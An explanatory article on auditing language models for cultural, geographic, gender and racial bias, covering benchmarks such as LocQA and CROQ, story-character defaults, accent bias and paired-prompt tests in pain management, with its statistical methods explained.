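Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green".

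They measured this gap in seven models, using questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Many of the questions offered an American option and a local one. The models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher when an English prompt began "I live in" and the country's name than when a prompt in the local language named no country. For one small model in Bengali, the gap was 68 points. The two prompts also differ in language, so the model's poor Bengali could explain some of that gap. But adding one local word to the prompt, such as a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap, so the lack of a local cue caused much of it.

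Models can also infer where a user is from but fail to use that information in their answers. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested models on conversations with clues to the user's country, such as a thermometer bought from the French retailer Fnac, followed by a question about a temperature, distance or price in a picture. The models could name the country about 80% of the time from one clue and almost always from two, but they used that country's units much less often. Instructing them to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap, at least for the larger models.

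With no clues about the user, the models mostly declined to guess the user's country. When they did guess, they most often named the United States, but they overwhelmingly used metric units. A model's defaults therefore may not fit one consistent person, and an auditor who finds an American default in one kind of question shouldn't assume it in others.

An audit's results also depend on the test format. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how well three models' answers fit documented norms in five English-speaking countries and in 70 others. The English-speaking countries' advantage ranged from −1 to 11 points when the models chose from a list, and from 22 to 26 points when they wrote their own answers. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss most of the skew that users would encounter.

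Users can name their country, but doing so has a drawback besides the extra effort. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write short stories with and without the user's country in the prompt. Naming it made the stories more alike, though only slightly for GPT-4o, and an AI judge rated them as more stereotyped.

### LocQA's questions and formulas

Mor-Lan and colleagues released LocQA, the source of the tax-year example, in April 2026. It has 44 questions, such as "When does the fiscal year start?" and "What is the national emergency phone number?" Sixteen bilingual annotators translated them into 12 languages and found the answers for 49 locales, giving 2,156 localized answers. The translations had to stay ambiguous about the country, so in Hebrew, for example, the annotators used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset."

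The researchers put each question to 32 models in every language, with no instructions. One of the 32, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also judged the replies, recording which of the known answers each reply presented as correct.

The first formula measures a lean toward the United States in the 11 languages other than English:

US bias = observed share − expected share

The observed share is the fraction of questions on which the reply includes the American answer, alone or in a list. The expected share accounts for local answers that happen to match the American one. For example, Indonesia's drinking age is 21, the same as America's, so answering "21" to a question in Indonesian is not evidence of an American default. To calculate the expected share, the researchers took the fraction of the language's locales that share the American answer to each question, then averaged these fractions over the questions.

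Suppose a language has two locales, A and B, and the auditor asks four questions.

| Question | Locales that share the American answer | Expected | Does the reply include the American answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age | A only | 0.5 | Yes |
| First day of the working week | A and B | 1 | Yes |
| Emergency number | Neither | 0 | Yes |
| Currency | Neither | 0 | No |
| Average | | 0.375 | 0.75 |

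The US bias is 0.75 − 0.375, or 0.375. Mor-Lan and colleagues calculate this for each language and then average the results, so that Spanish, with 20 locales, doesn't outweigh Hebrew, with one.

The second formula compares locales that share a language:

regional bias = observed share ÷ expected share

This is the same representation ratio, calculated from replies instead of web pages. Suppose three countries share a language and have different answers to all ten questions, so each has an expected share of one third. Some of the model's ten replies list two answers, giving 12 matches in total: eight with country A, three with B and one with C. The observed shares are 67%, 25% and 8%, and dividing each by the expected share gives regional biases of 2, 0.75 and 0.25. If countries share an answer, as several do with the peso, each gets credit for it. A model's overall regional score is the average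 distance of its regional biases from 1, which in this example is (1 + 0.25 + 0.75)/3, or 0.67.

### What LocQA found

On average, 50% of replies in languages other than English included the American answer, compared with an expected 26%, so the average US bias was 0.24. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the American content into the kinds shown in this table. They call the third kind "erasure", but it appears here as "replacement" because "erasure" has a broader meaning elsewhere.

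| Kind | What the reply does | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Adds the American answer to a correct local one | Asked in Korean for "my" phone code, lists Korea, the United States and Japan | 17.5% |
| Selection | Prefers the American answer where it is right for only some of the language's locales | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, gives 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number | 8.7% |
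| Replacement | Gives the American answer instead of a local one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, gives 17 September 1787 | 6.5% |
| Framing | Uses the United States or English as a point of comparison | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, compares them with English | 1.4% |

The most common kind is also the mildest. The Korean speaker gets the right code along with information they don't need, while the French speaker gets a date from another country's history. Replacement happened in about one reply in 15, and that rate is a better estimate than the headline average of how often the default would mislead someone.

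Within each language, the models repeatedly under-represented the same countries. In Spanish, they over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they over-represented France and under-represented Haiti, Congo and Mali. In English, they over-represented the United States and under-represented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia, so the Australian with a tax question belongs to an under-represented group even though Australia is rich and English-speaking.

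The researchers also repeated the questions with the country named ("Locale: Mexico"). Among models that got more than 70% of these right, the more accurate ones tended to give American answers in a larger share of their mistakes. This suggests that the American default persists longer than other kinds of error as models improve. Better models didn't necessarily give more American answers overall, because they made fewer mistakes.

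### Why post-training raised the US score

LocQA compares base and post-trained versions of open models from several families. Base models don't reliably answer bare questions, so Mor-Lan and colleagues gave both versions three solved examples whose answers are the same everywhere, such as 2 + 2. The post-trained version had more US bias in every family. It also tended to have less regional bias, meaning it treated a language's own locales more evenly.

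Both changes may occur because post-trained models list more answers, which spreads them among locales but also brings in the United States. The increase in the number of answers correlated strongly with the rise in US bias (0.95). Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance.

This makes the US score harder to interpret. If a model stops giving one local date and instead says "it depends on the country" and lists several, it will score worse if the list includes the United States, although many users would call that an improvement. LocQA also has no comparison country. Its judge checks only for the answers of the language's own locales and the American one, so a Korean reply that lists French, Brazilian and American phone codes counts only as American. To show that the United States is more than one of many foreign examples, an auditor would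 also need to count how often Korean replies include France or Brazil. The examples of replacement don't have this problem, because the local answer is missing from them.

A model can also score near zero on US bias by giving few concrete answers. The judge found neither a local answer nor the American one in 18.2% of replies, and the share ranged from 5% to 51% across models. Models that gave more concrete answers tended to have higher US bias. Dropping the replies with neither answer left the ranking of models much the same, but a score near zero could still mean that a model was either even-handed or evasive. Audits need to report clarifying questions such as "Which country do you mean?" separately from evasive replies, because only the questions are useful.

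### CROQ and the preference for Japan

A second benchmark from April 2026 seems to contradict LocQA. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) introduced CROQ, a set of 1,320 questions about culture, each asked in 24 languages, which makes 31,680 prompts. A typical prompt is "What values shape family life in region/place? Be brief. Choose yourself the place." Eight models answered every prompt, and GPT-4o mini extracted the places they named.

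Most replies named a country where the prompt's language is official. The table gives the share of such replies, then the number of times each model named Japan or the United States when the prompt was in some other country's language.

| Model | Own-language countries | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
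| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

Five models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and Gemini named the two countries equally often. "All" in the paper's title is too strong, and "obsessed" may be too, since these mentions of Japan come to about 13,000 in 253,000 replies. The preference was much clearer in English, where the models named Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 replies and the United States 2,028 times.

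The language of the prompt also affected the range of countries the models mentioned. Countries that use the prompt's language made up 31% of mentions in English and 83% in Assamese. Prompts in languages with more text in Common Crawl generally drew a wider range of countries. In Hausa, almost a third of replies named no identifiable place, so a narrow range there may partly reflect the models' difficulty with the language.

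CROQ and LocQA can both be right because their prompts differ. Someone who wants an emergency number needs the one that works where they are, so a model that answers has to assume a location. CROQ's instruction to "Choose yourself the place" invites an interesting example. A model could choose Japan for a question about family values and still assume that the user lives in Ohio. The instruction also keeps models from replying that the answer varies, as many assistants otherwise would, and forced choices produced misleading results in the opinion surveys too. CROQ is good evidence of which cultures models choose as examples, but weaker evidence of what they assume by default when the user hasn't told them to choose.

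The choice of models also limits these findings. Several were small, cheap versions, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and were already old when the paper came out. LocQA covers stronger systems, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but those date from 2025 and also have successors.

### CROQ's evidence on the training stage

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared eight base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. On average, per 1,320 questions, mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341, mentions of the United States rose from 299 to 343, and mentions of India fell from 146 to 92. The post-trained models named more countries in total, but their mentions were more concentrated on a few.

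They then looked at OLMo, a family of open models whose developer publishes versions saved partway through post-training. The largest change came at the first step, *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train the model on example answers. One OLMo model named the United States 97 times as a base model, 520 times after this step and 566 times at the end of post-training. Another named Japan 35, 395 and 478 times at the same stages.

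The researchers conclude that post-training pulls models toward the same two countries wherever their developers are, but the developer's home country seems to have mattered as well. In their data, the three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, named China about 45 times each on average before post-training and 214 times after.

The comparison of base and post-trained models is also harder to interpret than in LocQA. The base models needed a different prompt, with worked examples in which a model picks a country, and one base model still gave no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions. To check the effect of the prompt, the researchers gave the base models' prompt to three post-trained OLMo models. Japan and the United States remained prominent, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

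### Travel advice and descriptions of places

The prompts in the travel study by Qadri and colleagues named no destination, and whole regions were missing from the replies. (How many replies are needed to show that a region is really absent is a separate problem.) The regions that did appear were often represented mostly or entirely by one city. Every recommendation in Northern Europe was for London, and every one in Southern Africa was for Cape Town. In Western Europe, 94% were for Paris.

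Northern Europe would look well represented in a tally of regions alone, at 28% of replies, even though nobody was sent to Copenhagen or Dublin. Northern Africa looked more varied, with five cities, but it came up in only about eight replies, too few to say much about variety.

The companion study collected descriptions of cities using prompts that named each city. It therefore tested steered responses, such as a model's description of Lagos after a user has mentioned it. Nine of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture least were in Africa or Asia, as were seven of the ten whose descriptions mentioned the economy most. Together, the two studies cover a traveller's likely path, from a first reply that omits Lagos to a second, if the traveller asks about the city, that focuses on trade and growth.

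Both used Google models that are now obsolete, PaLM for the descriptions and PaLM 2 for the travel advice. Eleven raters in India coded the descriptions in December 2022, and the researchers acknowledge that such raters may not know enough about 50 cities to judge them well. The findings justify running the test on current models but don't show how those models behave.

### People in generated stories

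Stories are a convenient way to test defaults about people, because a writer has to call a character something. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. It uses 500,000 short texts collected in 2023 from five models, including ChatGPT and Claude 2.0. The 100 prompts covered school, work and relationships. One was for a story about "two American romantic partners who go on a date together". The word "American" fixes the country, so the study tests which Americans the models write about by default.

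White characters made up 71% to 84% of all characters, depending on the model and subject, compared with about 59% of the US population. Every other racial group was under-represented. Typical representation ratios (a group's share of characters divided by its share of the population) ran from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders in the same stories. Women's share of characters was slightly higher than their share of the population. Fewer than 3% of the romantic stories were about couples other than a man and a woman.

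Half the prompts added a difference in power, such as a star student helping a struggling one, and minority characters appeared in response to these. In the school stories, the name Maria came up 550 times with neutral prompts, 364 times as the star student and 13,580 times as the struggling one. John was more often the star than the struggling student. In one story by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria in Spanish, even though she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her native language. A count of Latino names across all the prompts would have looked like progress, so an auditor also needs to record the role each character plays.

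The models almost never stated a character's race, so the figures for race depend on first names. Shieh and colleagues took the racial breakdown of each name mainly from Florida's voter records, which cover 27 million people who reported their own race, and split each character across races in the same proportions. In their data, 74.9% of Sarahs are white, so a story about a Sarah adds 0.749 to the count of white characters and 0.251 to the count of characters of other races. If 60 stories are about a Sarah and 40 are about a John (88% white), the white share is 0.6 × 74.9% + 0.4 × 88%, or about 80%.

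This is better than labelling every Sarah white, but it assumes that the models name characters in the same pattern as Floridian parents name children. If every other detail in the stories fitted a white Sarah, the method would still count a quarter of the Sarahs as belonging to other groups, and so understate the skew. The method could also overstate the skew, because a Native American character called John would count as mostly white. The researchers found almost no names in the stories with even a 10% chance of belonging to a Native American, so names may not identify that group well. The voter file also had no separate category for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so the figures for those groups come from names on Wikipedia, a poorer source.

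One advantage of names over more exact labels is that readers see them. A child who reads a hundred stories about Sarah and John can notice that nobody is called Ahmed without seeing a racial breakdown.

### Talking animals

A later study, *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), avoids race and names and looks at stories about talking animals. Parents can now generate picture books with products such as Google's Gemini Storybook (University of Washington, 2026). The researchers gave six models the opening "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving, ..." and varied the animal and the place. They then used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal in each of 23,800 stories.

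| Writer | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral pronoun or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| All models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

The last row comes from 1,327 people who completed nearly the same story. On average, the models wrote about as many male animals as people did, but far fewer female ones, with neutral animals in their place. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers train models to avoid gender when it is unclear, to guard against stereotypes, and that this training removed "she" far more thoroughly than "he". They cannot confirm this from outside the companies. If they are right, training meant to reduce bias removed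 nearly all the female animals from the stories.

The models behind this average differ widely. OLMo mostly called its animals "it", which a reader could take as open to anyone. GPT-5.1 made its animals masculine far more often than the human writers did, so neutrality can't be the main explanation for its results.

The table's comparison with people is rough. Every person wrote about a river, while the models also wrote about farms, kitchens and shops. In the models' river stories alone, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female, so the models wrote fewer male animals than people did and far fewer female ones. The people were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, and may not write like the general public. The software did well when checked on 200 randomly chosen stories, but at a rate of 2.2%, only about four of those would have had a female lead, so the check included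 few of the cases that matter most.

None of this threatens the main result, since no plausible correction would bring 513 female animals and 9,673 male ones close to balance. The study covers only English, but *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports a related pattern in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili. Models reproduced a country's gender patterns when researchers asked about them directly, but leaned male when they generated media in those languages. Geography showed the same gap between what models report when asked and what they produce by default.

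### Automated judges

Open-ended replies take a long time to read, so both LocQA and CROQ use a language model as a judge to classify them. Mor-Lan and colleagues checked 80 of their judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 92%. They also repeated the analysis with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and the two sets of US bias scores correlated at 0.99. This correlation supports the ranking of models, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the bias, because the scores would also correlate if both judges miscounted in the same direction.

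Fernandez de Landa and colleagues report that their judge was 98% accurate on 264 replies. They tried three sets of instructions on those same replies and kept the best, so the figure is probably a little too high. The other two sets scored 91% and 94%. The replies were in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, so the test doesn't show how accurate the judge was in Hausa or Amharic.

In a perspective audit, a judge of this kind may supply its own default country when a reply names none and the instructions let the judge infer one. An auditor can limit this by counting only explicit mentions, but this will miss replies that plainly describe a place without naming it. Hand checks should include every language in the test and oversample rare outcomes, such as the female animals, because a random sample will mostly show that the judge can recognize the common ones.

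### How the expected share changes the result

The expected share in LocQA weights every locale equally, so a model that answers in French counts as unbiased only if it gives Haiti's answers about as often as France's, regardless of how many speakers each has. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that larger locales did better, and describe models as "demographic probability engines" that favour populous countries and erase smaller ones.

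Their own estimate of the effect supports a different reading. On average, locales with ten times as many speakers had a regional bias only 0.19 higher. In a language with two locales, one with 100 million speakers and one with 10 million, that gap would mean regional biases of about 1.1 and 0.9, so the large country would get 55% of the matches and the small one 45%. If the expected shares followed the number of speakers instead, they would be 91% and 9%. The large country's regional bias would then drop to 0.6 and the small one's would rise to 5, so the same replies would show a strong bias in favour of small countries.

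The animal stories have the same ambiguity. The models wrote 19 male animals for every female one, while the human writers wrote about three. In an analysis of 300 popular children's books that Nield (2026) cites in *'Virtually Absent'*, male animals were twice as common as female ones. The finding is unusually robust because the models favored male animals more than the human writers did, more than the children's books did, and more than an equal split would. But a model that wrote two male animals for every female one would match the children's books and still not treat the sexes equally.

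CROQ gives counts and a measure of how evenly they are spread, but no expected share. Whether Japan comes up too often depends on what you think a fair set of cultural examples would contain. China has more than ten times Japan's population and came up less than a third as often, but few people would want examples of dance or architecture allocated by population. Auditors should set the expected share before they collect replies, explain why they chose it, and publish the raw counts so that others can redo the calculation with a different standard.

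## Testing how well a system works for each group

A model with evenly spread defaults can still work badly for some people. For example, a phone line that transcribes speech might mistranscribe callers with certain accents, and counting countries or pronouns would not reveal that. To find such failures, auditors use *disaggregated evaluation*, which means reporting results for each group as well as the average.

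Suppose a health service tests a program that books appointments by phone. It runs the current version and a proposed replacement on the same 1,000 recorded calls and counts the correct bookings. (All the figures are invented.)

| Callers | Calls | Current version | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accent | 700 | 686 (98%) | 693 (99%) |
| Accent from elsewhere in the country | 250 | 234 (94%) | 247 (99%) |
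| Foreign accent | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 960 (96%) |

The current version gets 95% of bookings right on average, but only 60% for one group. The replacement has a better average but gets most of that group's bookings wrong. A manager who saw only the averages in the bottom row would install the replacement.

With 30 correct bookings out of 50 calls, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. The sample is large enough to show that these callers get worse service than the rest, but too small to show how much worse. Auditors should therefore collect extra cases from small groups and print the number of cases next to each percentage.

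Disaggregated evaluation became common in AI after *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They tested the programs on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had greatly reduced their errors. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of about 31% for darker-skinned women. Later that year NIST tested 189 face recognition programs and found that many produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

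Results sometimes need to be split by job as well as by group. General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, describes a Stanford-led study of a hiring test from the company pymetrics. Earlier audits had looked at outcomes in aggregate and found no significant racial disparities. But if Asian applicants had advanced at the rate of the most-selected racial group for each position, about 29,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. Pooled figures can hide such a gap when groups apply for different jobs. A group that mostly applies for jobs where many people advance can match everyone else's overall rate even if it advances less often in every job. The 29,000 figure probably reflects some chance variation, because some group has to have the highest rate for each position, but Asian applicants had the largest shortfall of any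 group.

### Three designs

Most disaggregated evaluations of language models follow one of three designs.

| Design | Example | What a gap can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task in different languages or accents | Several people read one interview answer aloud | The system handles some ways of speaking or writing worse than others | Whether the system knows anything about the speakers' lives |
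| Questions about each group's culture | What do people in Azerbaijan eat at weddings? | The model knows less about some places, if the questions are equally hard | Whether people from those places get worse help with ordinary tasks |
| Paired prompts that differ only in the identity mentioned | One medical case, with the patient described as a Black woman or a white man | Mentioning the identity changed the answer | Whether either answer was good |

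A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might transcribe a Nigerian caller perfectly and know nothing about Nigerian weddings.

### The same task in different accents and languages

*Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of how AI models score people in interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script, so the content of the answers can't explain the gap. But speakers in such tests may also differ in pace, voice and recording quality, so each accent needs several speakers.

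Accent seems to matter much less when a question has a right answer. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken exam questions. In one set of English results, accuracy ranged only from 78.75% to 80.5% across American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 5.25 points. A model that has understood an exam question can work out the answer whoever asked it, but scoring an interview takes judgement, which the accent may influence.

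The effect also varies between open-ended tasks. *VIBE* (2026) measured accent bias on five tasks and repeated the test with a second set of recordings. In the repeat, the average bias score was 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed a candidate. The models' ranking was similar in both sets of recordings, so the differences between models are unlikely to be due to the choice of speakers.

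When a system gives advice, the harm to a group may be hard to notice. *The Voice Behind the Words*, a 2026 test of three speech models and six accents, found that the models were about equally polite to everyone but gave more useful advice to speakers with some accents than others. One model's answers to a Southern British accent scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than its answers to an Eastern European one. For another model, the widest gap between accents was 0.14. An AI judge that picked the best and worst replies found no significant differences between accents, but human raters saw stronger differences. There were only 18 raters, but the disagreement is a good reason not to leave such comparisons entirely to an AI judge.

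Many voice products first convert speech to text, and Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major systems make far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. The usual measure is the *word error rate*:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

This formula treats all mistakes alike. If a patient says "Take fifteen milligrams in the morning", writing "fifty" for "fifteen" and leaving out "the" each give an error rate of one in six, or 17%, but only the first mistake is dangerous. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, add that the measure assumes a single correct transcript, usually in standard spelling. In a tonal language such as Yoruba, a transcript can also have the right letters but lose the tones that distinguish one word from another. The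 researchers recommend counting tone errors separately and asking speakers of the language which mistakes change the meaning.

Written dialect can affect a model's judgement too. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study in which language models associated different English dialects with different stereotypes. Removing names from job applications would not remove this cue.

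On translated questions, the gaps between major languages are now fairly small. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models on 500 questions from Global MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions. The models averaged 89.2% in English, 87.7% in Spanish, 86.2% in German, 86.0% in French and 85.8% in Japanese. The gaps between languages were larger on safety. Attempts to get harmful answers from the same models succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 44–48% of the time in the other four languages, and general language ability did not fully explain the difference. Similar exam scores in two languages are therefore poor evidence that a model is equally safe in both.

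Translating a test also doesn't change what its questions are about. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) cite earlier findings that 28% of Global MMLU questions need culturally sensitive knowledge and that 84.9% of its geographical questions focus on North America or Europe. A student taking the test in Japanese would still get geographical questions mostly about those two regions.

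### Questions about each group's culture

BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark, asks about food, celebrations, work, school and other parts of everyday life in different places. Native annotators from each place supplied the answers. A 2026 competition used BLEnD as its basis, and *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026) reports the multiple-choice results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is no longer a leading model, got 96.8% of the British questions right and 79.9% of the Azerbaijani ones. The best competition entry scored 98.5% overall, and its lowest score for any locale was about 92%, for North Korea.

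Those scores are less impressive than they look. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) explains that the multiple-choice questions are in English and that each of the four options represents a different country or region. A model asked which dish Azerbaijanis eat at a particular time may therefore be able to pick the one that sounds Azerbaijani without knowing when they eat it.

BLEnD also has short-answer questions without options, but their scoring is generous. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes the scoring rule, which counts a reply as correct if it contains any annotator's answer. A model that lists six dishes has six chances to be right, and it gets the same credit for one person's unusual answer as for the answer most people gave.

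*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticizes how BLEnD reuses questions across countries. The builders turn a question written for one country into a template, translate it and replace the country's name. Local people answer the questions but don't choose them. If a question about what Spaniards eat on a particular holiday is reused for another country, that holiday may be a minor one there, and the country's most important holiday may never come up.

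The gap between groups can also depend on how hard the questions are. *CultureForest* (2026) tests reasoning about cultural norms at three levels of difficulty. GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% on the easy questions and 51.3% on the hard ones, and the reported gap, presumably between the best- and worst-served cultures, rose from 14.8 to 82.6 points. Gaps between the highest and lowest scores need careful interpretation, because chance tends to widen them when there are more groups or fewer questions per group. If a model were equally good at questions about 50 cultures and answered ten about each, it would still score far higher on some cultures than on others by chance.

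Tests written for a single country can go into more depth. On *PUMA* (2026), a Polish benchmark that combines text with other media, Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0, the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.7, and Grok 4.20 scored 29.0. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but newer models can improve quickly. They don't show whether models serve Poles worse than Germans, because there is no German test of matched difficulty. CulturalBench covers 45 countries and does allow comparisons. Zahra and colleagues cite it as evidence of substantial gaps, but those results date from 2024, before any current model was released.

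A model may have learned a culture's foods and names and still favor Western ones. For *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) collected 2,173 social media posts in nine Asian languages and removed a name, dish or place from each. Some posts, such as "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try [blank]", suit only a local answer. The researchers compared the probabilities that four open models gave to Asian and Western words for the blank. The models gave the Western word the higher probability in 30–40% of cases, even where it made no sense. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the models used some of the context but missed a lot of it.

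### Changing only the patient's identity

American doctors have tended to give patients from racial and ethnic minorities less pain treatment than white patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether AI models do the same. For each medical case, the researchers changed only the patient's identity, using eight combinations of race and sex (four races and two sexes). Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment, and the researchers compared the results for each identity with those for a white man in the same case.

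The first study used four open models and six cases. The second covered 17 models in 24 configurations, since the same model can run with different settings, and added 50 clinician-written cases from an earlier dataset, Q-Pain. None of the second study's 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points. When the researchers corrected within each configuration separately, six differences were significant, all favouring Black patients.

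A paired test can fail to detect bias when the cases contain an answer the model can copy. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it in 61% and 83% of replies. Those replies couldn't show whether the models judged patients differently, so the researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or grimacing.

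A test can also suggest a bias that isn't there. Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of a white man called Greg Baker at 7.67 on average, the lowest of the 16 named patients. Todd Walsh, the other white man, got 7.77, in line with the rest. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the test, Gemma would have seemed to rate white men's pain lower than everyone else's. The difference is tiny and could be chance, but it shows why an auditor should use several names for each group.

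### Noise floors

Models often give different answers to identical prompts. The *noise floor* is how often this happens. In the first study's prompts that stated race and sex, Gemma changed its decision about a strong opioid in 17.9% of pairs of identical prompts. When the two prompts in a pair gave the patient different identities, the decision changed in 19.3% of pairs. Without measuring the noise floor, an auditor could have concluded that a patient's race or sex changed about one decision in five, although nearly all of those changes would have happened anyway.

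Many published figures lack a comparison with a noise floor. In an earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that swapping a patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Another study they cite measured noise floors of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models in a different clinical task. Some of the gender effect could therefore be noise, but finding out how much would require measuring the noise floor on the same triage prompts.

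A system can have a flip rate close to the floor and still treat groups unequally, because the rate combines flips in both directions. If random changes already flip 18% of decisions, half in each direction, a small extra shift against one group barely raises the total. The auditor also needs to measure the average difference between groups, in which random changes mostly cancel out.

Giving both prompts in a pair the same *random seed*, a number that controls the model's random choices, can reduce the noise. This cut Gemma's rate of changed opioid decisions from 19.3% to 5.7%. It had little or no effect on about half the seeded configurations in the second study, including all those that reasoned at length before answering.

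### Minimum detectable differences

The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest real gap that a test has a good chance of finding. For paired prompts, Young and Matthews calculate it as:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × *s*/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of pairs and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the usual cutoff for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

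Suppose *s* is 0.25 for the decision to prescribe an opioid, scored as 1 for yes and 0 for no. With 30 pairs, the test can reliably detect a gap of about 13 percentage points. It would take 196 pairs to detect a 5-point gap and 1,225 to detect a 2-point gap.

Repeating the same cases is a poor way to reach those numbers, because the formula assumes independent pairs. The first study had 30 or 60 pairs per identity, but they all came from six cases. If an auditor treats each case as one observation, even six differences in the same direction would occur by chance 2 times in 64, a *p*-value of 0.031. After correction for seven identities, the smallest *p*-value must be below about 0.007. Six cases cannot produce a *p*-value that low, however biased the model is, so the 50 Q-Pain cases supply most of the evidence.

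### What the null result supports

"No significant difference" can mean that a model treats groups alike or that the test was too weak to detect a difference. An *equivalence test* can distinguish the two. The auditor chooses the largest difference that would not matter, then checks whether the whole range of plausible values for the difference falls within that margin.

The pain ratings for the Q-Pain cases passed this test. All 238 differences were equivalent to zero within half a point, and 237 were equivalent within a quarter of a point. Patients usually notice an improvement only when their pain drops by about two points, so this is strong evidence that the models rated pain almost equally across groups in this task.

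The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, 229 of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid were within 10 points. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. The Q-Pain results ruled out a gap that large in nearly every comparison.

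The result applies to short prompts with short, structured answers. A longer medical note, a patient's dialect or a free-text reply might reveal a bias that this format hides. The researchers tested only small, cheap commercial models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and did not register their hypotheses in advance. Other medical audits have found gaps. FairMedQA, which they cite, reports accuracy differences of 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups across twelve models.

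A system can also treat every group equally badly. The share of replies that recommended the high opioid dose for the white man ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. Moving one version of Gemma from a local computer to an online service, which also changed its numerical precision and software, raised its high-dose recommendations by about 25 percentage points. In this task, the hospital's choice of model and settings could affect a patient's treatment far more than the patient's race or sex. An audit of one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both run the same model.

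### Benchmarks that leave groups out

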